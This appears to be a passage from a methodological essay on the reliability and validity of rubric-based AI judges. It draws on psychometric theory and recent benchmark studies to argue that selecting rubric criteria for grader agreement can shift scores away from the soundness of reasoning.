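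The boundary between irrelevant variance and error also depends on who the graders are. A preference for long answers produces disagreement if only one of two judges has it, but counts as reliability if both do. Language models trained on similar text may well share such preferences, so agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence of validity than it looks. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that combining human judges, AI judges and other data increases confidence in a finding without proving that any one judge is valid.

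### Criteria that all check the same thing

Higher reliability can lower validity even when a test contains nothing irrelevant. Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954, and *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces the reasoning to work from the 1940s. The psychometrician Ledyard Tucker considered a test of equally difficult questions. If each question became perfectly reliable, anyone who got one right would get them all right, and the only possible scores would be zero and full marks.

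If every question on a test divides people at the same point, as in Tucker's test, the scores separate people into two groups but do not measure differences within each group. If ability follows a bell curve and the questions divide people at the middle, the correlation between score and ability is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, despite perfect reliability. A test with a reliability of only 0.70 and no irrelevant variance would have a higher correlation, 0.84. A rubric would behave like Tucker's test if its ten criteria all depended on whether the answer had recognised one issue.

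Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the ordinary correlation is unsuitable here because the relation between score and ability is curved. With a suitable coefficient, the paradox occurs over a smaller range but does not disappear. He added that people often greatly exaggerate its effect on real tests of achievement and aptitude. More basically, he objected that one coefficient for a whole group averages over very different cases. He preferred to ask how well a test discriminates for a specified decision about a specified person. For example, a test with only two possible scores may be excellent for deciding who passes but useless for choosing the best candidate among those who do.

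The paradox is therefore a reason to match a rubric to its purpose, but little reason to suspect every reliable rubric. Irrelevant variance is probably the bigger concern for AI answers, and finding it requires evidence about what makes graders change their verdicts.

### When the construct changes and the verdict does not

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same when someone edits a text without affecting the construct, and should change when an edit does affect it. They measure each as a probability:

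$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{the edit preserves the construct})$$

$$R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{the edit changes the construct})$$

$S$ is called invariance, and $R$ is called construct sensitivity. Most earlier research on judges measured invariance, for example by checking whether extra length or different formatting changed a score.

Neither probability limits the other. A judge that approves everything has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, and one that reverses its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. More generally, a judge could keep its verdict with probability $s$ after harmless edits and reverse it with probability $r$ after substantive ones. Because no edit is both harmless and substantive, $s$ and $r$ can take any values independently. Although this judge is artificial, it shows that perfect invariance would not guarantee any sensitivity.

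Chen and colleagues tested real judges by asking whether scientific sentences claimed more than their evidence supported. Some edits to the sentences widened a claim's scope, such as by extending it to more people or replacing "some" with "all". Others made a claim stronger without widening it, by deleting a hedge, deleting the conditions of the experiment or adding a word like "substantially". Harmless edits changed only the formatting, the register or the order of clauses.

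One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and a third supplied the judges. Three human annotators decided whether each edit mattered by comparing 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which was the original. On average, any two of them agreed 85.2% of the time. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 substantive edits and 96 of the 190 harmless ones. They discarded two further kinds of harmless edit, both of which added words, because the annotators could not agree that the additions left the claim unchanged.

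Using people to check the edits was important. In an earlier version, a model had to confirm that each edit widened the claim, and it rejected all 12 of the verified strength edits it was given. Each time, it identified the change but classified it as unimportant. A test built on its decisions would have included only changes that models already treat as important.

Seven judges then graded the sentences on a scale. To compare sensitivity fairly, the researchers chose a pass mark for each judge at which at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits (invariance) but changed them after only 31.9% of substantive ones (sensitivity). Sensitivity ranged from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

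Those two judges also show that consistency is weak evidence of validity. When regrading the same sentence, Llama 4 Scout gave the same grade 97% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 41% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because Haiku uses more points on the scale, which makes an exact repeat less likely. Random variation cannot explain Haiku's higher sensitivity, because Haiku changed its verdict after only about 8% of harmless edits.

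The judges were better at noticing wider claims than stronger ones, with average sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262. All seven judges showed a gap in this direction, though for one it was only 0.003. The average gap was 0.121, and resampling the original sentences gave a plausible range of 0.052 to 0.189. Edit size does not seem to explain the gap, since the median change in sentence length was about 5% for both kinds of edit.

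The reason for the gap is less clear. Chen and colleagues had predicted it because they expected a deleted hedge to leave no trace for a judge to notice. But judges noticed deleted conditions more often (0.379) than added intensifiers (0.235), the opposite of what that explanation implies. They also found that a different grouping, devised afterwards, fitted the results somewhat better than scope and strength.

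The examples below show the same kinds of edit to a sentence about the blood pressure study. The sentences are invented, but the percentages are the seven judges' averages for each kind of edit in the experiment.

| Edit | Sentence | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | After eight weeks on the drug, average blood pressure was lower in these twenty patients, and the drug may have contributed. | | |
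| Clauses reordered | Average blood pressure was lower in these twenty patients after eight weeks on the drug, and the drug may have contributed. | No | 8.4% |
| Population widened | After eight weeks on the drug, average blood pressure was lower in patients with hypertension, and the drug may have contributed. | Yes | 29.9% |
| Hedge removed | After eight weeks on the drug, average blood pressure was lower in these twenty patients, and the drug contributed. | Yes | 21.0% |

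Removing the hedge turns a cautious statement into a causal claim that a study without a control group cannot support. The judges changed their verdicts after only about one in five such edits.

The rubric for the doctor's question gives three points for a conclusion no stronger than the data support, so it relies on this ability. A judge that missed the overstated conclusion in Answer A would give it all ten points and Answer B seven. A second judge with the same weakness would agree, and the agreement would look like confirmation. The flaw in Answer A may be easier to catch than a single altered sentence, because the answer's remark about the missing control group draws attention to it.

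Answer A gets seven points for mentions. Even a perfect judge would award the same seven if the answer's conclusion were corrected, and competent graders would agree on them before and after the correction.

The figures need some caution. Most of the seven judges were small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better. The sentences came from four domains, but Chen and colleagues do not report results for each domain. A judge might also lower its grade after an edit without crossing the pass mark, which would count as no change. Their abstract states that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite directions, but they had not yet run that experiment. They also expect that combining several judges would improve invariance without changing sensitivity, but they had not tested this.

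Developers often check judges against human preferences as well as against each other, but Chen and colleagues found that surface features can partly predict those preferences. They trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Given two answers, these predictors picked the preferred one in 55 to 67% of cases on four public benchmarks, where guessing would achieve 50%. The highest figure was for human votes, so a judge could agree with those votes about two times in three without assessing whether either answer was correct. The researchers could not tell whether the voters had chosen largely by length.

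### Agreement that comes from a shared rubric

Graders who use the same rubric have already agreed on what to look for. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) tried to measure how much this contributes to the agreement between their scores. Three leading models of the time, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, judged answers to 100 writing tasks. In the key experiment, the researchers varied how much of the rubric the judges shared and measured the average correlation between their scores on answers from two models.

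| What the judges shared | Answers by DeepSeek-R1 | Answers by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so each wrote its own rubric | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The names of five dimensions | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A full rubric written by Claude | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| A full rubric prepared in advance and reused throughout | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Agreement more than doubled when the judges shared five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), even though each judge still wrote its own criteria under them. Sharing a full rubric added almost nothing. When Claude wrote the rubric, only Gemini and GPT could be compared, and their agreement went from 0.59 to 0.61 on one model's answers and from 0.68 to 0.65 on the other's.

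Average agreement across the two models rose from 0.24 to 0.62 when the judges shared the names. Song and colleagues conclude that rubric structure accounts for about 62% of agreement, apparently because the increase is 62% of the final figure. They add that most of the agreement reported in the literature is an illusion created by standardised instruments.

The percentage is uncertain because Song and colleagues elsewhere report average correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 for what they describe as the same procedure, with each judge writing its own rubric. They do not reconcile these figures with the 0.22 and 0.25. If we start from the higher figures, shared names would account for only about 23% of the agreement. Neither percentage necessarily applies to other models, because the two models had the highest average scores in the larger study, where judges agreed relatively little about their answers.

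A more serious difficulty is that judges who write their own rubrics may be measuring different things. If one teacher marks essays for spelling and another marks them for argument, a low correlation between their marks doesn't show that either is a poor judge. Telling both to mark the argument would increase their agreement, and the increase would be real, because one of the main purposes of a rubric is to decide what graders should measure.

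Shared headings may have increased the construct variance that the judges' scores had in common, the irrelevant variance they had in common, or both. An independent measure of quality could distinguish these possibilities, but Song and colleagues had no human ratings and acknowledge that they cannot say which method is more accurate. Their experiment shows that the instrument has a large effect on agreement, but not that the resulting agreement is mostly unrelated to quality.

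Song and colleagues offer some more direct evidence of shared mistakes. In one task, a model wrote an investor pitch for a Chinese education company, and judges using an ordinary rubric scored it above 9 out of 10. The researchers report that none of the judges noticed that China had banned the company's business, for-profit school tutoring, in 2021. When the judges had to write down relevant knowledge before grading, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's to 3.7, while Gemini's was 9.9.

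This would be a clear case of judges agreeing because of a professional appearance, but the details are doubtful. Claude and GPT, quoted in the appendix, describe the company as a provider of vocational education, which a ban on school tutoring might not cover. They also found contradictory financial projections, a problem that doesn't depend on the ban. The example makes it plausible that judges can overlook the same flaw, but it doesn't show how often they do.

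### What reliability is needed for

Disagreement between graders still matters, because even a rubric full of excellent questions is of little use if the answers are close to random. If two graders are trying to measure the same thing and their scores correlate at 0.30, neither grader's scores can correlate with the construct at more than about 0.55.

Differences between graders can also distort comparisons. In Song and colleagues' knowledge exercise, Gemini gave the highest score of the three judges in 90% of cases, averaging 9.0 against 7.1 for Claude and 6.9 for GPT. If Gemini graded one company's model and GPT graded another's, the first model could appear to lead by about two points even if the two were equally good. Using a single judge for both would remove this distortion, but not any bias that judge has toward one model's style.

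How much agreement a developer needs depends on the comparison, and a judge reliable enough to rank models on a leaderboard may still be too unreliable to choose between two good answers. In the larger study, the three judges ranked 32 models' average scores almost identically, with a mean correlation of 0.99. For individual answers from the same model, the correlation averaged 0.72. Averaging over 100 tasks cancels much of the random error, and the models were easy to rank because they ranged from barely coherent to very capable.

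Low agreement between graders is also a useful warning. Baltes and colleagues describe a study in which Ahmed and others tested six language models on ten annotation tasks in software engineering. Where the models agreed with one another, they also tended to agree with people, and they did badly on tasks where people often disagreed. A developer could use disagreement between model judges to find answers that need a human reader. However, the study concerns labelling software data, and agreement with people is imperfect evidence of validity.

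O'Neill (2024), in *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment*, defends reliability on the further ground that it expresses values such as fairness and consistency. A student should not fail because of which teacher read the essay. But she criticises the habit of reducing reliability to agreement between graders. An essay question may be so badly designed that students' answers do not reflect how well they write, and then even perfect agreement between graders would not help. The same applies to AI benchmarks, since a model's score on ten tasks may be a poor guide to its score on ten others.

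### When experts disagree for good reasons

In 1994 the measurement theorist Pamela Moss asked whether there can be validity without reliability. As O'Neill recounts, she argued that consistency among independent readers requires a good deal of standardisation, and that standardised tasks cannot capture some kinds of intellectual work. She did not propose to abandon reliability, but suggested that in such cases the readers who know the context best should interpret all of a person's work together, debate their interpretations and reach a decision by consensus or compromise.

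Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied to Moss that whether validity is possible without reliability depends on what reliability means. If it means only correlations between raters and similar coefficients, validity is possible without it. If it means that the evidence is credible enough for the intended conclusion, validity is impossible without it. A correct conclusion reached by luck from doubtful evidence is not valid. Mislevy therefore accepts Moss's point about coefficients, but her readers must still show why others should trust them.

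The ceiling derived earlier assumes that every grader measures the same construct and that any difference between them is error. Suppose instead that good medical advice has two equally important and uncorrelated parts, the choice of treatment and the handling of risks. One expert judges only the treatment and another judges only the risks, both perfectly. Their scores are uncorrelated, yet each correlates at 0.71 with the quality of the advice, and their sum correlates with it at 1. Having both experts score only the treatment would make them agree, but it would discard half of the information.

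Real experts overlap more than this and make mistakes, so a developer needs a way to tell informative disagreement from error. *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment* (Schutz and Moss, 2004) did this by examining the readers' reasons. In a Connecticut trial, three pairs of experienced teachers read the same portfolio by a beginning English teacher, which included lesson videos, samples of students' work and the teacher's own commentary. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 was a pass, the pairs gave it 1, 3 and 4.

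The pairs of readers largely agreed about what good teaching is and cited much the same evidence. One pair accepted that most of the classroom discussion was simple question and answer, but emphasised the moments when the teacher went beyond it. Another pair noticed those moments but treated them as exceptions. Schutz and Moss conclude that the readers had built different but defensible overall accounts of the teacher from the same facts.

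All three pairs gave a second portfolio a score of 1, for similar reasons. Before the pairs read either portfolio, the people who trained the readers had picked this one as a clear example and the disputed one as difficult, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Two portfolios chosen for contrast cannot show how common such ambiguity is, but they show that readers can disagree because of the case itself.

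Routine checks could easily have missed the disagreement. If the disputed portfolio's only readers had been the pairs who gave it 3 and 4, it would have looked like a comfortable pass with a minor difference over the mark. Schutz and Moss also warn that the usual ways of increasing agreement, such as more explicit criteria and separate scales for separate aspects, can hide ambiguity without resolving it. Someone decides in advance how conflicting evidence will count, or a formula determines this afterwards, and AI rubrics typically use both methods.

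Schutz and Moss cite a case in which greater reliability accompanied lower validity. In research on the health professions that Swanson, Norman and Linn reported in 1995, the more reliable scoring method had lower correlations with the outcome of interest. Schutz and Moss add that such comparisons are rare because most studies of scoring methods look only at consistency and efficiency.

They propose that readers should learn to flag ambiguous work, which could then go to a committee or prompt a request for more evidence. Both options cost money, and more evidence may only complicate the decision. O'Neill describes a cheaper arrangement that Washington State University used to place new students in writing courses. A single reader decided whether each student belonged in the regular course, as most did, and a panel of experts discussed the rest.

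Once readers have talked to each other, their judgements are no longer independent, so their agreement cannot be used to estimate reliability. But expert judgement can be consistent without discussion. In another placement system that O'Neill describes, a researcher named Smith had each reader decide whether a student belonged in the course the reader had most recently taught. He found these decisions more reliable than scores from the traditional method, in which trained readers apply a common scoring guide.

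## Why the demand for agreement favours criteria about mentions

Smith's readers agreed without a common scoring guide, presumably because each of them knew one course well. AI developers rarely have graders like that. A cheap model usually does the grading, so an expert's knowledge of what makes a good answer has to reach it as written criteria, and a criterion that graders mark inconsistently is a nuisance. Developers who rewrite or delete such criteria may also change what the score measures. The argument has four steps:

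1. Developers write, keep and drop criteria partly according to how consistently graders can mark them.
2. Graders mark mentions more consistently than they mark soundness.
3. In expert work, soundness makes up more of the construct than mentions do.
4. Selecting criteria for consistency therefore moves points away from the construct.

An author who cares mostly about sound reasoning may still end up with a rubric about topics if the criteria about reasoning keep failing quality control. Plenty of evidence shows that developers select for consistency. The claims about mentions and soundness are harder to establish, and some data count against them.

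### From first draft to published rubric

The selection of criteria starts with the instructions given to the people who write them. PRBench required criteria to be "binary (true or false) and objective". It is easy to write such a criterion for whether an answer names the filing deadline, but harder for whether its litigation strategy is wise, since good lawyers may differ and a strategy may be only partly wise.

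A second professional then reviewed and edited each PRBench rubric, and an automated check looked for criteria that broke the writing rules. Akyürek and colleagues report that independent experts then endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that the criteria are accurate and relevant, but experts who are asked to agree or disagree with each criterion are not looking for missing ones. The rules also told authors to cover every aspect of a perfect response, which discourages omissions. But an author who cannot put some aspect into objective, true-or-false form has to either leave it out or break the rule about form.

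*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) uses rubrics that native speakers wrote for questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. One of its six rules is that a criterion must be "Verifiable without external search". For example, rubric writers should list the three winners of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics instead of writing "Names a Nobel Prize winner in Physics in 2023", so that the judge needs only the rubric and the answer. Under another rule, "Mentions the capital of Canada" becomes "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa".

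The Canadian example complicates the argument, because the rule makes the criterion better. The original version is a mention criterion, and an answer that gives the capital as Toronto would arguably meet it. The new version is an assertion criterion, which is just as easy to mark, and the Toronto answer fails it. So the demand for checkability favours any criterion whose answer the author can write down in advance, not just mention criteria, and it works against soundness criteria.

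When graders disagree over a draft rubric, developers often reword it. For *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about computational science, an annotator scored five practice cases, and the researchers compared those scores with ones they had already agreed on. Where the scores differed, the researchers tightened the rubric and kept their own scores. Other researchers discard the disputed criteria. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, leaves out the whole chemistry section of an existing benchmark, partly because its expert-written criteria were "vague or hedged". Some hedges are careless, but a chemist may also hedge because the correct answer is uncertain.

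Many developers now filter criteria by rule. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, ran the same judge three times with the same settings and removed any criterion whose verdict changed. This filter and four others removed 35% of the original 12,920 criteria. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which tests financial research reports, is much stricter. Three AI judges grade ten reports, and a criterion is kept only if all three agree on all ten. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) describes an automatic method that breaks criteria into smaller ones and chooses among them by how well they separate answers, how much judges agree, how stable the scores are and how little the criteria overlap. None of these four measures whether verdicts match an expert's.

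*MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, filters criteria differently. Three experts vote on each criterion, and two votes are enough to keep it. This selects for what experts think is worth asking, which isn't necessarily what graders find easy to mark.

Educational testers have faced a similar temptation. Tannenbaum and Katz (2021) observe in *Validity Considerations in Complex Task Design* that a testing company can drop or replace a short test question with poor statistics, but can't so easily discard a long performance task because it has invested too much in creating it. A task for an AI may likewise have taken a lawyer hours to write, but each criterion in its rubric is a single sentence, as easy to drop as a short test question.

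### How much a strict filter removes

A little arithmetic shows how severe a unanimity rule can be. Suppose $K$ judges each give the wrong verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of one another and from one answer to the next. They are unanimous about an answer if all of them are right or all of them are wrong. With $M$ answers, the probability that a criterion survives is

$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)^K + \varepsilon^K\right]^M$$

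*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula to criticise the rule. With three judges and ten reports, a criterion that each judge gets wrong 2% of the time has a 0.55 probability of passing the filter. If the error rate is 10%, the probability is 0.04. The filter therefore deletes 96% of criteria that judges mark with 90% accuracy, which is good by most standards.

Suppose an author drafts equal numbers of mention criteria with the 2% error rate and soundness criteria with the 10% rate. About 93% of the criteria the rule keeps will be mention criteria. The error rates are invented, but the example shows that a moderate difference in difficulty can produce a very lopsided rubric. Chen, Sun and colleagues say that the rule removes informative and uninformative criteria at the same rate, which holds when every criterion has the same error rate, as their derivation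 assumes. If the informative criteria are the more difficult ones, the rule removes them at a higher rate.

Real judges tend to make the same mistakes, so more criteria meet the demand for agreement than the formula predicts. Some of the extra criteria will be soundness criteria on which the judges agree only because they are all wrong in the same way.

*FinResearchBench II* also deletes any criterion on which all ten reports get the same verdict, so a stock phrase that every report contains earns no points. However, this filter does not restore a soundness criterion that failed the unanimity test. When Chen, Sun and colleagues tried hard filters on more varied answers, no criteria survived for high-risk tasks and only four survived for creative tasks. Those counts do not separate criteria that failed because of disagreement from those that failed to distinguish the systems.

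### Errors that nobody can list in advance

Automatic grading also requires a rubric that works on answers its author hasn't seen. This favours criteria about desirable content, because good answers to the same question have a lot in common and an expert can list most of what they should contain, while bad answers can go wrong in too many ways to list.

*RubricAtlas* (2026) tests AI research agents with rubrics drawn from expert reports, and some of its criteria describe errors. One AI judge found the listed error in 262 of 25,164 checks (about 1%) and another in 151 (0.6%), so either the reports contained few errors or the rubrics listed the wrong ones. The two judges gave the same verdict on 99.0% of these checks, but mostly because both rarely found an error. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39.

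Abdoli and colleagues avoided the problem by having experts fix the criteria for desirable content before seeing any answers, then add penalties for the mistakes each model's answer contained. One question asked what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes, whose names come from their colours, red and green. One model's answer failed all five criteria for desirable content, which were worth 37 points, and the expert added six penalties worth 26. One penalty was for giving the word for 250 dinars as the name of the larger note, and another was for tracing the names to inflation after 2003.

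Probably no one would have put those two mistakes in a rubric beforehand. Without the penalties the answer would have scored 0, the same as a blank page. With them it scored −70%, which better reflects how badly it would mislead a reader.

The contrast with *RubricAtlas* isn't a controlled experiment, because Abdoli and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models found difficult. Their method also loses much of the advantage of automatic grading, since an expert has to read every answer from every new model and could grade it at that point. A developer who wants a cheap, reusable rubric will mostly have to do without penalties for unforeseen mistakes, even serious ones.

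### The blood pressure rubric after filtering

Suppose a developer tests the blood pressure rubric by having two graders mark twenty answers. They agree on 95% of verdicts for each of the five criteria about mentions, but on only 70% for the criterion about whether the conclusion is too strong. The developer requires 80% agreement and deletes that criterion, which raises average agreement from 91% to 95%. Answers A and B tied under the full rubric, but now Answer A, which gives worse advice, scores 7 out of 7 and Answer B scores 4 out of 7. The developer sees only the improved agreement.

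The developer could rewrite the criterion instead. "States that the study cannot show that the drug caused the fall" is easy to mark. Answer B meets it and Answer A doesn't, so the tie remains. "Discusses the limits of the study" is also easy to mark, but both answers meet it, so Answer A wins 10 to 7. Either version would fix the disagreement, so the agreement figure gives the developer no reason to choose the better one.

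*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested rewriting on a larger scale. Five AI judges scored texts with existing rubrics, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings. For news summaries, agreement between the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Rewriting randomly chosen other clauses in the same way left agreement at about 0.57, so the procedure had found the clauses that mattered for agreement.

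The rewriting didn't bring the judges any closer to human experts. The rank correlation between their scores and the experts' changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting didn't even produce the gain in consensus that Han and Kim had set as their threshold. These results show that a developer can improve the agreement figure without bringing the judges' scores closer to the experts', but they don't show that selecting for agreement does harm, since no loss was clearly distinguishable from zero.

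### When filtering does no harm

Filtering shifts a rubric away from its construct only if the criteria that survive are less relevant than the ones that don't. Let $v$ be how much a point on a criterion reflects the construct, and let $p$ be the probability that the criterion survives. If averages count each criterion by its points, then in a large pool the average relevance of a point after filtering is

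$$\bar{v}_{\text{after}} = \bar{v} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p, v)}{\bar{p}}$$

If survival and relevance are unrelated, their covariance is zero and filtering shortens the rubric without making it worse. If they rise together, filtering improves the rubric. Filtering makes it worse only if the covariance is negative. In the earlier example, mention criteria survived with probability 0.55 and soundness criteria with probability 0.04. If a point for soundness has a relevance of 1 and a point for a mention 0.4, average relevance falls from 0.70 to 0.44. The formula treats criteria as separable, which they often are not, but it shows that the argument has to prove a negative covariance.

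Relevance here must mean the relevance of the verdicts graders record. Even a criterion about something important contributes nothing if graders judge it at random. This is the best reason for deleting criteria with low agreement, but whether it justifies deletion depends on how bad the grading is.

If a grader judges the conclusions of Answers A and B correctly with probability $q$, Answer A gets $7 + 3(1-q)$ points on average and Answer B gets $4 + 3q$, so Answer A leads by $6(1-q)$. The answers tie if the grader is always right. If the grader tosses a coin, Answer A leads by three points, the same as when the developer deletes the criterion, so any grader who does better than a coin toss narrows the lead. At $q = 0.75$, two independent graders would agree only 62.5% of the time and many developers would delete the criterion, but keeping it would halve the lead.

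Chen, Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence that filtering can help. Their method, which is less strict than a unanimity rule, estimates how often judges agree on each criterion and keeps the criteria above a threshold. At the strictest setting, it kept 286 of 624 criteria for one set of financial tasks. On a set of legal tasks, filtering raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743.

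That is a substantial gain, but only in how accurately judges mark the remaining criteria. Removing the hardest questions from an exam would also make its marking more accurate, but might make the exam worse. Testing whether the filtered score is a better measure of legal work would require comparing the total with a separate judgement of each answer's quality. How much the judges agreed on a legal criterion was only weakly correlated (0.13) with how well they matched the humans on it. For the financial tasks, where the reference verdicts came from language models, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.59.

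*PReMISE* (2026) compares rubrics from several automatic methods and finds that the rubrics with the highest agreement between judges are not the ones that best predict which of two answers people prefer. The comparison covers too few methods to establish whether agreement and relevance generally diverge, but it gives a reason not to assume that they rise together.

### Whether mentions are easier to mark

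The most direct evidence comes from a chemistry exam that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test their software. Teaching assistants had already marked the students' answers criterion by criterion, so the researchers could compare an AI judge's marks with theirs. One question asked why each electron removed from a silicon atom is harder to remove than the last, and why the fifth is so much harder than the fourth. The kappas, which measure agreement, come from 32 answers, and the researchers inferred the points from the students' total marks.

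| What the answer had to do | Points | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the fifth electron feels a higher core charge | 1 | 0.93 |
| Say that the third and fourth feel the same core charge | 1 | 0.87 |
| Say that repulsion between electrons decreases | 1 | 0.83 |
| Say that the third and fourth are at the same radius | 1 | 0.60 |
| Say that the fifth is at a smaller radius | 1 | 0.45 |
| Connect lower repulsion with lower potential energy | 1 | 0.36 |
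| Fully explain how potential energy determines the energy needed | 2 | 0.32 |

Where a partial explanation could earn one point instead of two, the kappa was −0.39, because the judge kept giving credit that the teaching assistants had withheld.

A developer who kept only criteria with a kappa above 0.4 would keep the five statements of fact and lose every criterion that requires the student to connect them, including the most valuable criterion in the table, which has the lowest kappa. A student who listed the five facts and explained nothing would then go from 5 out of 8 to full marks.

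Another question on the same exam, about why atoms absorb only certain frequencies of light although any frequency above a threshold can knock an electron out, gives a different result. The judge's kappa was higher for the full explanation (0.55) than for the plain statement that frequency is proportional to energy (0.37). The same cut-off would delete the criterion for the statement and keep the one for the explanation. All of these figures are rough, because there were only about 30 answers per criterion.

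Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI judges grade long research reports. The judges disagreed more than average on criteria about critical analysis, as the argument predicts. But they disagreed on 21.5% of criteria with words like "mention", exactly the overall rate, and on 21.1% of criteria about explanation. The classification relied on keywords and its categories overlap, so a criterion like "mentions that the method fails because the sample is small" could count as a mention, an explanation or both. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a criterion is easy to mark because it contains the word "mentions".

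Physicians' disagreements raise a different doubt, about how much a criterion's wording affects agreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on AI medical answers. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed somewhat more when a criterion used evaluative language rather than factual or procedural language, but a model that included this feature and the lengths of the criterion and answer explained only about 1% of the variation. Which criterion they were judging accounted for 4 to 7% of the disagreement, and nearly all the rest depended on the particular case.

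If that pattern is general, a filter that deletes criteria because of disagreement is choosing them largely by chance, and the covariance in the formula will be close to zero. However, there were only 34 criteria and most were evaluative, so the data contain few criteria about simple mentions to compare with the rest.

A criterion can also be hard to judge for reasons that aren't apparent from its wording. All five of Abdoli and colleagues' AI judges differed more from the human experts on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. The most accurate judge was off by an average of 12.2 percentage points on cultural questions and 8.2 on linguistic ones. The researchers attribute the difference to criteria that depend on a native speaker's intuition, such as whether the phrasing is authentically Iraqi. Adding a list of facts to the rubric would not settle that question.

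The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the argument. Judges do best when they can compare an answer with something in the rubric, and worse when they have to follow an inference or decide for themselves what is appropriate. Whether the criterion asks for a mention or a full statement seems to matter less.

### Whether filtering removes what matters most

No experiment can show that soundness makes up more of the construct, because that depends on what someone wants to measure. For the doctor it plainly does, since a wrong conclusion makes the rest of the answer useless or worse. For many professional questions it is less clear. One PRBench task asks how a bank can stay above its minimum liquidity ratio in a crisis, and its author gave the maximum ten points for providing at least three numerical warning triggers. A treasurer may need the triggers more than anything else, or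 the author may have valued good judgement about the crisis and the triggers were the part of it that could be written as a criterion. We can't tell which from the rubric alone. Presence-based criteria also carry a large share of the weight in published rubrics, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that selection put it there.

The weights that rubric writers give to criteria allow a partial test. Rao and Callison-Burch graded research reports that came with rubrics, in which AI researchers had marked each criterion as nice to have, supporting or core. If selecting criteria for agreement removes the ones that matter most, judges should disagree most about the core criteria.

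| Importance | Raw agreement, all three systems | Kappa, all three systems | Raw agreement, strongest system | Kappa, strongest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice to have (1 point) | 74.2% | 0.48 | 73.0% | 0.42 |
| Supporting (2 points) | 80.9% | 0.57 | 76.6% | 0.39 |
| Core (3 points) | 80.8% | 0.53 | 77.2% | 0.31 |

Across all three systems, the two judges disagreed most about the least important criteria. If a developer discarded every verdict on which they differed, the core criteria's share of the points would stay at about 23%. On this evidence, filtering would mostly remove verdicts on optional details.

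The strongest system, Gemini DeepResearch, had its lowest kappa on the core criteria, even though its raw agreement was highest there. This is probably because a strong system meets most of the core criteria, which raises the agreement expected by chance. A developer filtering by raw agreement would keep these criteria, but would be inclined to drop them if filtering by kappa. Developers also spend much of their effort comparing strong systems, so weak grading of the core criteria is most harmful for these systems.

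A criterion can be important without testing whether the reasoning is sound, though, since a core criterion may require only that a response name a central finding. The table is therefore evidence against the fear that filtering deletes whatever experts value, but it doesn't show whether filtering deletes criteria about reasoning in particular. The chemistry exam suggests that it sometimes would.

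### The case for checkable criteria

The comparison so far has assumed that graders try to apply soundness criteria honestly, but a vague criterion often leads them to mark something else. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model falls back on surface features, such as fluency or promotional language, when researchers leave a construct unclear. In the paper's demonstrations, changing the wording, context or model shifted the results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

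*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested how length affects judgements by padding answers, mostly with filler, and asking four models to choose between the padded and original versions. Three tended to prefer the padded version, while Claude slightly preferred the original. All four usually recognised the better answer when the longer one really was more complete, so they were not judging by length alone. But a judge deciding whether Answer A "gives good statistical advice" could easily be swayed by how thorough it looks. Five questions about its content would at least keep that impression out of the score.

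The strongest evidence for specific criteria comes from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026). Without a rubric, three Claude models passed every correct report, but also 75 to 100% of reports that had missed a finding. Six hand-written checks passed 96% of the correct reports and caught every flaw.

The same experiment shows why checkability isn't enough. The researchers also tried a model-generated checklist, and the judges using it passed between 0 and 4% of the correct reports. The judges agreed closely under both checklists, accepting good reports with the hand-written one and rejecting them with the other. The hand-written checks worked because of their content, and they worked just as well when the researchers rewrote them as a paragraph for the judge to read as a whole. A developer can thus get the benefits of specific criteria without breaking everything into mentions, provided that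 somebody who knows the subject decides what to specify.

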